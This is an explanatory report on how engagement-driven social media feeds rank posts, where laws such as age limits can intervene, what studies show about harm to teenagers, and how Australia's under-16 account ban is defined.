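# Do age limits and access bans correct engagement-driven ranking on social media?

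## How does a feed choose what to show, and where can a rule intervene?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos in an app such as Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or X. Most feeds contain more than anyone has time to look at. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began ranking posts, its users were missing 70% of what was in their feeds, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). So platforms use a recommender system, software that selects and orders the items each user sees. Every such system has a ranking objective, the quantity it is designed to maximize. On the large platforms, this is mostly predicted engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time.

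Legislators in several countries blame these feeds for harm to children, and many of their responses so far concern age. Australia bars people under 16 from holding accounts, the United Kingdom has codes on how services must treat children, and a number of US states have passed age-verification laws. Such rules can keep a child away from a feed without changing how it works for anyone else. Whether they do more depends on which part of the system they affect.

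### From a few thousand posts to one screen

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes four stages in choosing what a feed shows. Moderation software first removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough search then narrows the remaining posts, possibly millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. A model scores each one. A final pass reorders the list, for instance to keep one prolific account from filling the screen.

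Outsiders know X's version best, because the company has published parts of its code several times since March 2023. The first release made X the first major platform to disclose its engagement formula, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt that 2023 system in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. The system gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts for each request, about half of them from accounts the user followed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 code in *A Code-Level Audit of X* and put the pool at about 1,700 posts, with about 35 separate sources supplying posts from accounts the user does not follow.

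Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the viewer is to take each action on a list, such as liking, replying to or reposting, for every candidate post. The default model in the 2025 code made 15 such predictions. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 release, that version made about sixty, including predictions of unwelcome actions such as muting, blocking and reporting.

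In Narayanan's summary, the model uses how similar users engaged with similar posts to predict how a user will engage with a post. It contains no theory of what makes a post good. It identifies similar users mainly by their past behaviour. Age, gender, language and location help while an account is new but matter less as the behavioural record grows, which it does quickly. Someone who uses TikTok for an hour a day over four years, skipping half the videos and watching the rest for twenty seconds each, leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

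The system then combines the predictions into one number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), taken over every action on the list

*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, gives the score of Instagram's main feed in this form and adds that the live version also multiplies some groups of terms. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts and can be accurate or inaccurate, from the weights, which are the company's judgement about how much each reaction should count. This distinction matters for anything a regulator might try. In X's 2023 formula, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a 2% chance of a reply added as much to a post's score as a 54% chance of a like. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply had a weight of 5.0.

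As JOPR explains, the formula multiplies each of these weights by the probability that this particular viewer will take the action. It does not count reports or likes that have already happened. A claim that spread after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes, was therefore a misreading. The weight on reports was 468 times the weight on likes, but a rare action needs a large weight to have any effect.

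The last steps are filtering and reordering, although some filtering happens earlier. Before scoring, the 2025 code dropped duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the viewer had already seen. After scoring, it could also remove posts that X's language model, Grok, had flagged as gore, adult content, spam or violence. In the August 2026 code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, while posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. X adds advertisements and account suggestions last.

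### Why engagement, and how it fails

A company may care about revenue, whether users come back next month, or even whether they are better off for having visited. These goals are little help in choosing between two posts for one person, because nobody can trace next month's visit back to a single post. Engagement is easier to use because the platform learns within seconds whether the user reacted to each post. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who explained in 2016 that they trained their model on watching behaviour, even though they also had thumbs-up ratings and surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more data on watching.

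Engaged users also return and see more advertisements. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected the evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with staff from seven platforms. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Both comparisons were with the full production ranking, which uses more than engagement predictions, so the figures overstate the effect of ranking by engagement alone. Still, a company that abandons this kind of ranking should expect to lose a good deal of the attention it sells to advertisers.

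Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for value to the user. The failure at issue in the debate over feeds occurs when engagement rises and that value does not. Brown gives the example of a user who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it, or been distracted by their spouse talking to them. The platform records twelve seconds in every case and will probably show more videos of that type. Only the user's stated preference, what they say they want when asked, could distinguish these cases, and the recommender seldom has it.

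The same confusion occurs with replies on X. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users whose feeds tended to amplify posts at odds with their professed values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the researchers traced much of this mismatch to replies, though replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. People reply to what angers them, and a formula that gives replies a large weight cannot distinguish angry replies from friendly ones.

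Platforms have long known about the problem and have sometimes acted on it. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to a measure that included watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more users stayed in the long run. In 2018, Facebook introduced a formula meant to favour posts from friends and family over those from media and brands, and gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. Staff later found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020, the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this simply moved the reward to posts that provoke arguments, but concedes that nobody outside the company can be sure without more internal documents.

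The proxy can even mislead the company that relies on it. Facebook once removed many of the quality terms, including those that pushed down clickbait, from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues put the ordinary length of an experiment at one to two weeks, and in a test that short, removing the quality terms would have looked like an improvement.

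Quality terms of this kind are common, and no large platform optimises engagement alone. Brown reproduces a simplified formula that adds to a post's score for likes, comments, shares and viewing time. It subtracts 10 times the probability that the post is clickbait, 7 times the probability that it is low-quality news and 6 times the probability that it comes from a fake account. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual posts, and several had built models to predict the answers. Chen and colleagues report that Instagram adopted a term because it raised users' expressed interest in recommended posts by 0.63%, although it reduced time spent by 0.118%. A feed can fairly be called "engagement-driven" when engagement supplies most of the positive terms in its formula, even if the formula also contains other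 terms. The presence of those other terms is weak evidence that the failure has gone away.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of platform objectives, from highest to lowest: company goals such as daily users or revenue, the yearly targets of individual teams, the measures that decide whether a new feature launches, and the quantities inside the ranking formula. The ranking objective belongs to the lowest level, but platforms keep adjusting it to serve the levels above. On Instagram, automated experiments tune the weights against a few headline metrics. If a rule fixes one weight, the experiments continue to tune all the others against the same metrics.

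### Where a rule can act

Legislators have six places to intervene, and only one of them is the formula itself.

| Point of intervention | What the rule changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who may hold an account or use the service | A minimum age of 16 |
| Interface features | What surrounds the ranked list | Hidden like counts, no autoplay |
| Eligible items | Which posts can enter the list | A filter for videos about self-harm |
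| Data | What the predictions may draw on | A feed option without profiling |
| Objective | Which outcomes count, and how much | A required term for users' own ratings |
| Revenue | What the company earns from attention | A ban on some kinds of targeted advertising |

An access restriction acts before the pipeline starts. It requires age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, from identity documents to an estimate based on face or behaviour. Users who pass or evade the check get feeds built with the same weights and filters as before. A 14-year-old with a false birth date gets a feed fitted to how 14-year-olds behave, since the model can infer age from viewing patterns.

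Interface rules cover features such as endless scrolling, notifications and public like counts. Defaults matter a great deal. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite from a court case, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Interface rules can change how long people stay and how they feel about it, even if the order of posts stays the same.

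A content constraint removes or demotes certain items and leaves the ranking of the rest unchanged. It suits material that is harmful in itself, but it doesn't affect items that only just comply with the rules. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that engagement rises as content approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when people say afterwards that they did not like it. If he was right, the posts that move up after filtering will often be those most similar to what was filtered out.

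Rules on data can change the predictions a feed uses to rank posts. A personalised feed selects items using data about the user's behaviour or account, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. A platform can meet a requirement like this with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and has no engagement formula. It can also keep a formula with the same weights and use cruder predictions, for example by showing everyone what is popular.

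An objective-level correction changes what the ranking maximises by altering the weights in the score or the terms they multiply. Chen and colleagues write that on Instagram, adding a term that uses existing predictions is a configuration change that ships in hours and can be reversed as quickly. The legal and political objections are harder to overcome than the engineering. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* warns that many laws about how platforms sort content raise serious First Amendment problems and invite government control over the flow of information. These objections partly explain why a legislator might prefer to restrict access by age.

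*A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) argues that companies' business models drive the design of their feeds, and that the safest design is sometimes not the most profitable. A tax or a limit on advertising would change companies' incentives for designing their ranking systems without regulating the code itself. The effect would be indirect and hard to predict, but this is one of the few approaches that would affect a company's top-level goals as well as its ranking formula.

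### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed scores posts on only two kinds of engagement, with a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a comment. Post A is a clear explanation of something the viewer has been wondering about. The viewer has a 0.10 chance of liking it and a 0.02 chance of commenting, so it scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Post B is a provocation. The viewer has a 0.06 chance of liking it and a 0.08 chance of commenting, so it scores 0.06 + 0.80 = 0.86 and ranks above Post A.

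Now the law bars a 15-year-old from the service. She no longer sees B, which may benefit her, but B still ranks first for everyone else, with a score of 0.86.

Suppose instead that a content constraint removes B, but a third post, C, is slightly milder than B and just within the rules. With chances of 0.06 and 0.07, C scores 0.76, well above A, so the feed shows C rather than A.

A correction to the ranking objective might add a term to the score. The platform asks a sample of users "was this worth your time?", trains a model to predict the answer for everyone, and gives that prediction a weight of 2. The prediction is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so A now scores 0.30 + 1.40 = 1.70 and B scores 0.86 + 0.60 = 1.46. The feed ranks A above B for both adults and teenagers, without removing anything.

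The survey term changes the ranking only if its weight is large enough. With a weight of 1, B would still win by 1.16 to 1.00, yet the company could truthfully say that it takes users' own judgements into account. Lowering the weight that seems to cause the problem is not enough either. With no survey term and the weight on comments cut from 10 to 1, B still leads by 0.14 to 0.12. Li and Gao found something similar in their simulation of X, where retuning the weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts from unreliable sources and sometimes increased it.

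The example leaves out a point in favour of access restrictions, which is that they can also change the feed for users who remain. Predictions for each user draw on the behaviour of similar users, so when a large group leaves the service, the data behind everyone's predictions changes. Suppose teenagers had written most of the comments on posts like B, and without their data the model lowers an adult's predicted chance of commenting from 0.08 to 0.02. B's score drops to 0.26, below A's 0.30, so the law has changed what adults see even though the weights are the same. But the shift could as easily go the other way if teenagers had been the ones liking A, and nobody would have chosen either result. A would also keep its lead only as long as the new data favoured it. A change in the feed after a ban therefore doesn't prove that the ranking objective has changed.

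### Three tests of a correction

Anyone who claims that a measure has corrected the ranking, rather than just moved people away from it, should be able to say whether the ranked output changes for people still on the service, whether that change lasts after the optimiser adapts, and whether outsiders can verify it.

The question about output is included because a company can announce a new formula and leave the feed much the same, as the arithmetic of A and B shows. This standard can be met. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked people's feeds by the values they wanted to see, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement order. A different objective can therefore produce a very different feed from the same posts. An access restriction could also pass this test, either by changing the predictions or because a company redesigns its product after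 losing its youngest users, but showing this would require examining the feeds of the users who remain.

The adaptation test is harder to pass. "The optimiser" here means the software that retunes the weights together with the people who decide what it should aim for. Chen and colleagues report what retuning did to one change. They had added a term to the part of Instagram's ranking that fills the top of a session. The term rewarded posts likely to hold a particular viewer longer than they hold viewers on average. At launch it raised the number of sessions by 0.066%. After eight weeks in which the rest of the formula kept changing, the gain was 0.009%, too small to distinguish from zero. The term still increased time spent, but it no longer detectably increased sessions. Meta wanted those extra sessions. If a regulator imposed a term against a company's commercial interest, that term would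 face the same drift, and the company would have less reason to resist it. In the worked example, raising the weight on comments from 10 to anything above 14 puts B back on top with the survey term still in place.

Creators adapt too, by making whatever the new formula rewards, and this can take longer to appear than the effect of a retuned weight.

X has been more open about its ranking than its competitors, so its releases are a good measure of how much outsiders can verify. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the running system depended on something missing from the 2025 code release. The missing pieces included the ranking models and the working values of 30 ranking weights, which were all set to 0.0 in the published files. A reader could see which reactions the system predicted but could not tell which ones raised a post's ranking. An early 2026 release also left out the working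 values, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out. The August 2026 release included the parameters that weight each signal, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot.

Published weights allow outsiders to check some claims about a feed. That same month Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study of replies by saying that the company had given its reply predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait, posts designed to provoke anger, by an order of magnitude. The code that JOPR examined appears to contain the same change, but it adds 15 to a base weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other. That makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen times as "15x" suggests. The code can't confirm the fall in ragebait, because the repository contains the formula but not the feeds it produced. Bekavac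 and Mayer stress that outsiders also cannot confirm that the code a company publishes is the code it runs. They conclude that finding out whether a feature really affects recommendations requires observing the live system as well as reading its source.

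## Does the harm come from the ranking or from using the platform at all?

An age limit directly remedies only some of the harms of social media. A 14-year-old may sleep badly because she is on her phone at midnight, feel worse about her body because her friends post flattering photos, or get messages from an adult stranger. All of this could happen on a service with no ranking formula, and much of it stops if she has no account. But a recommender system may also show her more posts about starving herself because she lingered on a few. Barring her from the service protects her from this only until she reaches the minimum age, because the system still works the same way.

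To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give teenagers differently ranked feeds, keep their time on the app equal and follow their health for months or years. None of the studies described here does all of that. Most of the experiments recruited adults, and most of the studies of children record what they see without changing it.

### How engagement ranking changes what people see

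The closest comparison of ranking objectives comes from Twitter, shortly before it became X. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025) asked 806 American adults to install a browser extension. The extension saved the first ten tweets in each person's personalised feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order, judging what emotions the author expressed, what they felt themselves and whether they wanted to see similar tweets. For political tweets, they also rated partisanship, hostility, and how the tweet made them feel about their own side and the other side.

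The table shows the difference between the engagement-ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

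Engagement ranking also raised partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents by 0.24 each, and readers felt worse about those opponents by 0.17. They felt sadder (0.09) and more anxious (0.12), but also happier (0.12).

Users only slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking picked to those in a chronological feed, and they liked its political picks less. Yet engagement ranking keeps people on the service for longer, so time spent, which is used as a proxy for how much people like what they see, went up while their liking for the tweets barely changed or fell.

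Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets, ranked by stated preference. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and the top ten made up the feed. Compared with the engagement feed, it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and less partisanship. Its drawback was that the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the other side, while hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility sharply without pushing people further towards their own side. The study had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement formula, so a platform with millions of candidates might get quite different results.

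Later work on X agrees with the main finding. In the study of 715 users that 404 Media reported, posts from followed accounts reflected people's stated values, so the mismatch came from what the algorithm amplified. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first.

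The audit shows that the ranking objective can change the emotional content of a feed for the same person on the same day, but it does not show harm to children. All the participants were adults, and they reported reactions to single tweets, not their health over time. Twitter's engagement feed could also include posts from accounts the user did not follow, so some of the difference may come from a wider pool of posts rather than from the ranking weights.

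### What happens when people leave

Researchers have tested the other explanation, that using the platform causes the harm, by paying people to stop. The largest such experiment, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. All were 18 or older and used the app for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards, both groups reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

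Leaving Facebook improved this combined measure by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either change would move an average user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram result missed the team's threshold for significance after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the measure by 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but it fits the widespread worry about Instagram and young women, and these women were the participants closest in age to the girls whom age limits are meant to protect.

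Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Instagram spent about as much time on their phones as before, because they moved to other apps. If they felt better, it was probably because of something about Instagram rather than less time on the phone. This doesn't show that the ranking was responsible. Someone who leaves Instagram also stops seeing friends' holiday photos and public like counts, and several of the apps people switched to, such as TikTok and YouTube, also rank by engagement.

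An earlier study suggests that a social network can do harm without a ranked feed. Allcott and colleagues cite Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), who found that Facebook worsened college students' mental health as it spread across campuses in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed then, so engagement ranking didn't cause the harm.

In 2020, Meta ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury. According to Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025), court documents state that people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact* reports the plaintiffs' allegation that Meta then stopped the research and argued internally that negative media coverage had influenced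 the answers. A Meta researcher disagreed and wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta's objection has some merit, since people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having the comparison group also deactivate, for one week, and still found a small benefit.

Felton (2026) argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that trials like these measure what happens when one person, usually an adult, quits for a few weeks after years of use, whereas the worry about teenagers concerns what happened when nearly all of them joined and stayed for years. Felton is replying to people who cite the trials' small effects as a reason to doubt that social media explains the decline in teenagers' mental health. A girl who quits alone still goes to school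 with classmates who compare themselves with influencers, show her posts from their own phones and make plans in an app she no longer has. Her life might change much more if the whole class left.

This helps the case for age limits, because a ban that works removes a whole age group at once. The benefit could therefore be larger than the trials suggest, though Felton doesn't claim to know that it is. The same reasoning applies to ranking. If one person's feed is re-ranked, creators keep making the same posts for everyone else, but a new objective for the whole platform would change what is worth posting.

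### What teenagers' accounts receive

Auditors can see part of what a platform offers children by opening accounts with a false age. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, has run some of the best-known tests. It is named after Molly Russell, who died in 2017 at age 14. A coroner found that harmful content on social media had contributed to her death. For the foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), researchers registered accounts as a 15-year-old girl in the UK and used them to browse posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. They then watched 300 recommended videos on Instagram and 342 on TikTok, and classed 97% of the Instagram videos and 96% of the TikTok videos as likely to be harmful.

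Those percentages include posts that promoted suicide or mentioned methods, as well as posts expressing intense hopelessness, which the researchers counted because they become harmful when someone watches many in a row. The accounts had already shown a strong interest in the subject, so the results show what the system offered after it had learned that interest. The charity doesn't claim that the accounts represent a typical child with that interest. On TikTok, the most extreme material was three to eight times more common in the recommended feed than among the most popular posts under related hashtags. That comparison is more direct evidence about ranking than the 96% figure, because the extreme posts were available by both routes but appeared more often in the recommended feed.

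Accounts with no such history see far less. For *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), Xue, Corso and colleagues set up ten accounts aged 13 and ten aged just over 18 in Italy and collected more than 7,000 videos over four days. A language model classified under 10% of the videos as harmful when the accounts only scrolled and about 28% when they searched for risky terms, with almost no difference between the age groups. These rates are rough because the model used only the video descriptions, and when people checked a sample, they found about 59% of the flagged videos harmful.

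Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, found that 15% of the videos YouTube recommended to 13-year-olds' accounts during passive scrolling were harmful, against 8.17% for 18-year-olds' accounts. But they used only one account for each combination of platform, age and behaviour, and gave the child accounts on YouTube the loosest parental settings. One account is too few because results can vary widely between accounts of the same age. In Xue and colleagues' test, the typical account for a 13-year-old got about 2% harmful videos, but two of the ten got roughly 14% and 25%.

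The studies define harm differently, so the gap between under 10% and 96% does not cleanly measure personalisation. Still, one would expect such a gap from a system that learns from each user's behaviour, and it means that an average across all teenagers is a poor guide to the few who are in trouble.

Safety settings have not reliably stopped platforms from recommending harmful content to teenagers. In spring 2025, Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* tested five new Instagram Teen Accounts, which have protective settings switched on by default. All five received recommendations of sexual content, and four received posts about body image and disordered eating. In People vs Big Tech's *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children from suicide, self harm* (2026), four accounts registered to 13-year-olds received posts romanticising suicide and promoting eating disorders even with TikTok's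 Restricted Mode on. Both samples are tiny and were collected by campaign groups, but university teams have found similar failures. NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* reports that 51 of 86 child-safety features on four apps were broken, hard to find or missing.

Test accounts can't measure how often real children have this experience. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, acknowledges that simulated users tend to have a single interest and a new account, while real teenagers have several interests and years of history. Surveys provide some of the missing information. In spring 2026, over a third of British 13- to 17-year-olds surveyed by the Molly Rose Foundation (2026) said they had come across high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders.

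Meta has better data. In the 2023–24 school year, its researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies, then examined what those teenagers had seen on it over three months. Reuters obtained the study, and Deccan Chronicle published the Reuters report as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. For the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5% of what they saw was related to eating disorders or focused on and judged bodies, compared with 3.3% for the others. Wider categories of troubling material, including risky behaviour and cruelty, made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% of what the others saw.

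The researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of causation. Teenagers who already felt bad may have looked for such posts. But engagement ranking would produce this pattern in either case, because it responds to someone lingering on a post whatever the reason. A chronological feed could also produce some of it if these teenagers followed more accounts that shared such posts. Nobody outside Meta can tell how many of the posts came from accounts the teenagers had chosen to follow and how many from recommendations.

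Meta's existing tools, designed to catch posts that break its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Most of this content didn't break the rules. Filters can't remove content they can't detect, which is a practical reason to look at the ranking itself. Meta says that since July 2025 it has halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers see on Instagram.

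The company's own researchers had earlier attributed harm to both the ranking and the platform. In 2020 they concluded that social comparison was worse on Instagram than on TikTok or Snapchat because Instagram focuses on bodies and lifestyle, according to an account in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021). They also cited users' habit of sharing only their best moments, which would continue even if the ranking changed. But they warned that the Explore page, where an algorithm picks the posts, could lead users deep into harmful content.

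### How much harm is there to explain?

Many researchers doubt that social media has done much measurable damage to teenagers on average. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that the association between social media use and well-being was small. The psychologist Candice Odgers has argued that such findings don't support blaming social media for the decline in young people's mental health. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, the best-known defenders of the opposite view, argue that the effects are not small and that averages hide greater harm to girls.

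A US National Academies committee reviewed this literature in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) and concluded that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Most studies measured use and well-being at a single moment, so they cannot show whether time online made teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers spent more time online. The committee also weighed the benefits. Gay and transgender teenagers, for example, may find support online that they lack at home, and social media use is associated with fewer depressive symptoms among them, though also with more bullying. The committee judged broad restrictions on young people's access to be neither practical nor desirable.

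Yet the same committee described how ranking could do harm. A feed that prioritizes provocative posts, especially ones similar to posts the user has reacted to before, can create a feedback loop. The committee also thought a small average effect might conceal good and bad experiences that cancel out. The Los Angeles Times' *Science doesn’t yet support broad restrictions on teens’ access to social media* (2023) reported that committee members asked for studies of specific features and for access to companies' data. Without those, nobody can tell how much of any harm comes from the ranking.

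Larger studies of teenagers have since given more reason to doubt that time alone causes the harm. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and found no sign that time on social media or gaming caused later mental health problems, according to Briefly's *Social media time does not increase teenagers' mental health problems*. This finding is weaker evidence against the view that harm depends on what a child sees, because two pupils who each report three hours a day may have entirely different feeds.

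Orben is now helping to run Born in Bradford's *The IRL Trial*, in which 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 either use an app that caps their daily social media use for six weeks or carry on as usual. The researchers planned to launch it in schools in autumn 2026 and will measure anxiety, sleep and bullying. They describe it as the first trial of its kind in healthy teenagers. Much of the argument so far has relied on adults, who may have formed their habits and their sense of themselves before they joined social media. The National Academies also note that adolescents are more sensitive to rewards and find it harder to regulate emotion. The effects on children could well be larger than those in the adult experiments, but we can't tell from the adult results by how much. The trial won't show whether the harm comes from ranking, since both groups will use the same feeds.

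### Which harms depend on the objective

Repeated exposure to posts about self-harm or eating disorders is the clearest candidate for a harm that comes from the ranking. Such posts would exist under any formula, and some children would search for them, but engagement ranking adds the repetition. A different objective could reduce it, though ranking by what users say they want might not be enough. Instagram and TikTok both let the Molly Rose Foundation's testers mark posts about suicidal thoughts as ones they wanted more of. A child in distress might do the same, and a feed ranked purely by stated preference would then show that child more of them.

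Prolonged scrolling also depends partly on the ranking objective. People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when the companies gave them a mostly chronological feed, though notifications and endless scrolling matter too. Danish researchers cut adolescents' use by more than a third with a short prompt whenever they opened an app, and *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* reports no decline in well-being. The prompt led the teenagers to open the apps less often, but they stayed longer each time, so it did little to counter what kept them there.

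Sleep depends on when teenagers use social media as well as on the feed. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) tested three restrictions for a month in families with 13- to 17-year-olds. In interviews for DSIT's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), families reported the most consistent sleep benefits from an overnight curfew, which did not change the ranking. Many teenagers used the apps earlier or later instead. Social comparison depends on both the platform and its ranking. Friends' best photos would appear in a chronological feed too, but a ranking formula determines how many strangers' bodies appear alongside them.

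Grooming has much less to do with how posts are ranked. It requires an adult to find a child and talk to them privately, and NYU's auditors found that some apps still let adults message teenagers. Recommender systems can help adults and children find each other. The US campaign group Fairplay found that Instagram suggested adult strangers for teenagers to connect with. The sensible fix is a rule about whom the app may suggest and who may send messages. Changing how the feed ranks posts would not affect private messages, but a child without an account can't receive them on that service.

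Bullying by classmates is the harm that depends least on the ranking objective. An engagement formula might show a humiliating post to more people if it draws many comments, but classmates already know each other and can share the post in a group chat that has no ranking. An age limit would help if the whole class left the platform and didn't regroup elsewhere.

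## What has Australia's under-16 ban changed?

Australia became the first country to try to take a whole age group off social media at once when its under-16 ban took effect on 10 December 2025. If children benefit mainly when their classmates leave too, the benefit should appear there first. Surveys since then have found that most of the children covered by the ban still use the platforms, and none of the published results show whether anyone's feed has changed.

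### A duty about accounts

The ban is an amendment to Australia's Online Safety Act that requires providers of certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). According to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25*, the aim is to reduce the risk of harm to under-16s from these platforms, but the law's only means is controlling who has an account.

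Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers ten services to be covered by the duty: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty, but companies can be fined. The maximum fine was initially A$49.5 million. eSafety, quoted by the US think tank AEI, says the duty is "about systems and processes, not individual accounts", so finding a 13-year-old on Snapchat doesn't by itself prove a breach. The test is whether the company's efforts as a whole were reasonable.

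The duty doesn't cover viewing. Several platforms let people watch or read without logging in, and a child can also borrow a parent's or sibling's account. If a 14-year-old opens YouTube as a guest, a recommender system still chooses videos for her. It lacks her account history, which probably makes its predictions worse, but it can respond to what she watches during the visit. She also doesn't get any protective settings that a child's account would have.

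### Which services the ban covers

The original definition covered services with a significant purpose of social interaction, where users can link to each other and post material. In March 2026 the communications minister, Anika Wells, added a design condition in a new section 4A of the rules under the Act. *Social media minimum age restrictions* (Gascoyne, Sivell and Grassi, 2026), written for the law firm Clayton Utz, explains the condition.

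A service now falls under the ban only if it has a recommender feature or a logged-in feature. It has a recommender feature if it can select and display material using information linked to a user's account, as "for you" and "explore" feeds do. It has a logged-in feature if people need an account to use an endless feed, feedback such as like counts, or time-limited posts such as disappearing stories. A feature counts even if the company switches it off by default.

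When the government announced the rule, the Department of Infrastructure said these recommender systems were designed to be addictive. But the condition does not address what a recommender maximises.

Suppose a company built a feed that ranked posts by how likely each user was to say afterwards that they had been worth the time. To predict that, it would use the user's past behaviour and answers. Because these are information associated with the user's account, the ban would apply, and the company would have to keep 15-year-olds out just as TikTok does. The ban would apply even to a chronological feed if it scrolled endlessly and people needed an account to see it.

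Suppose a discussion site lists the posts with the most comments in the past hour, in the same order for everyone. This is ranking by engagement, and it would put a provocation above a clear explanation that drew fewer comments. But the site uses no account data to choose posts. If visitors can also scroll the list and see like counts without logging in, and the site has no disappearing posts, the ban appears not to cover it, so it would have no duty under this law to refuse a 12-year-old an account.

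Such cases are unusual. The largest platforms combine personalisation with engagement ranking, so account-based recommendation is a fair way to identify the services that worry parents. eSafety's list of ten services stayed the same after the change. But account-based recommendation is still only a proxy for engagement ranking, so a company that replaced engagement with a better ranking objective would remain under the ban.

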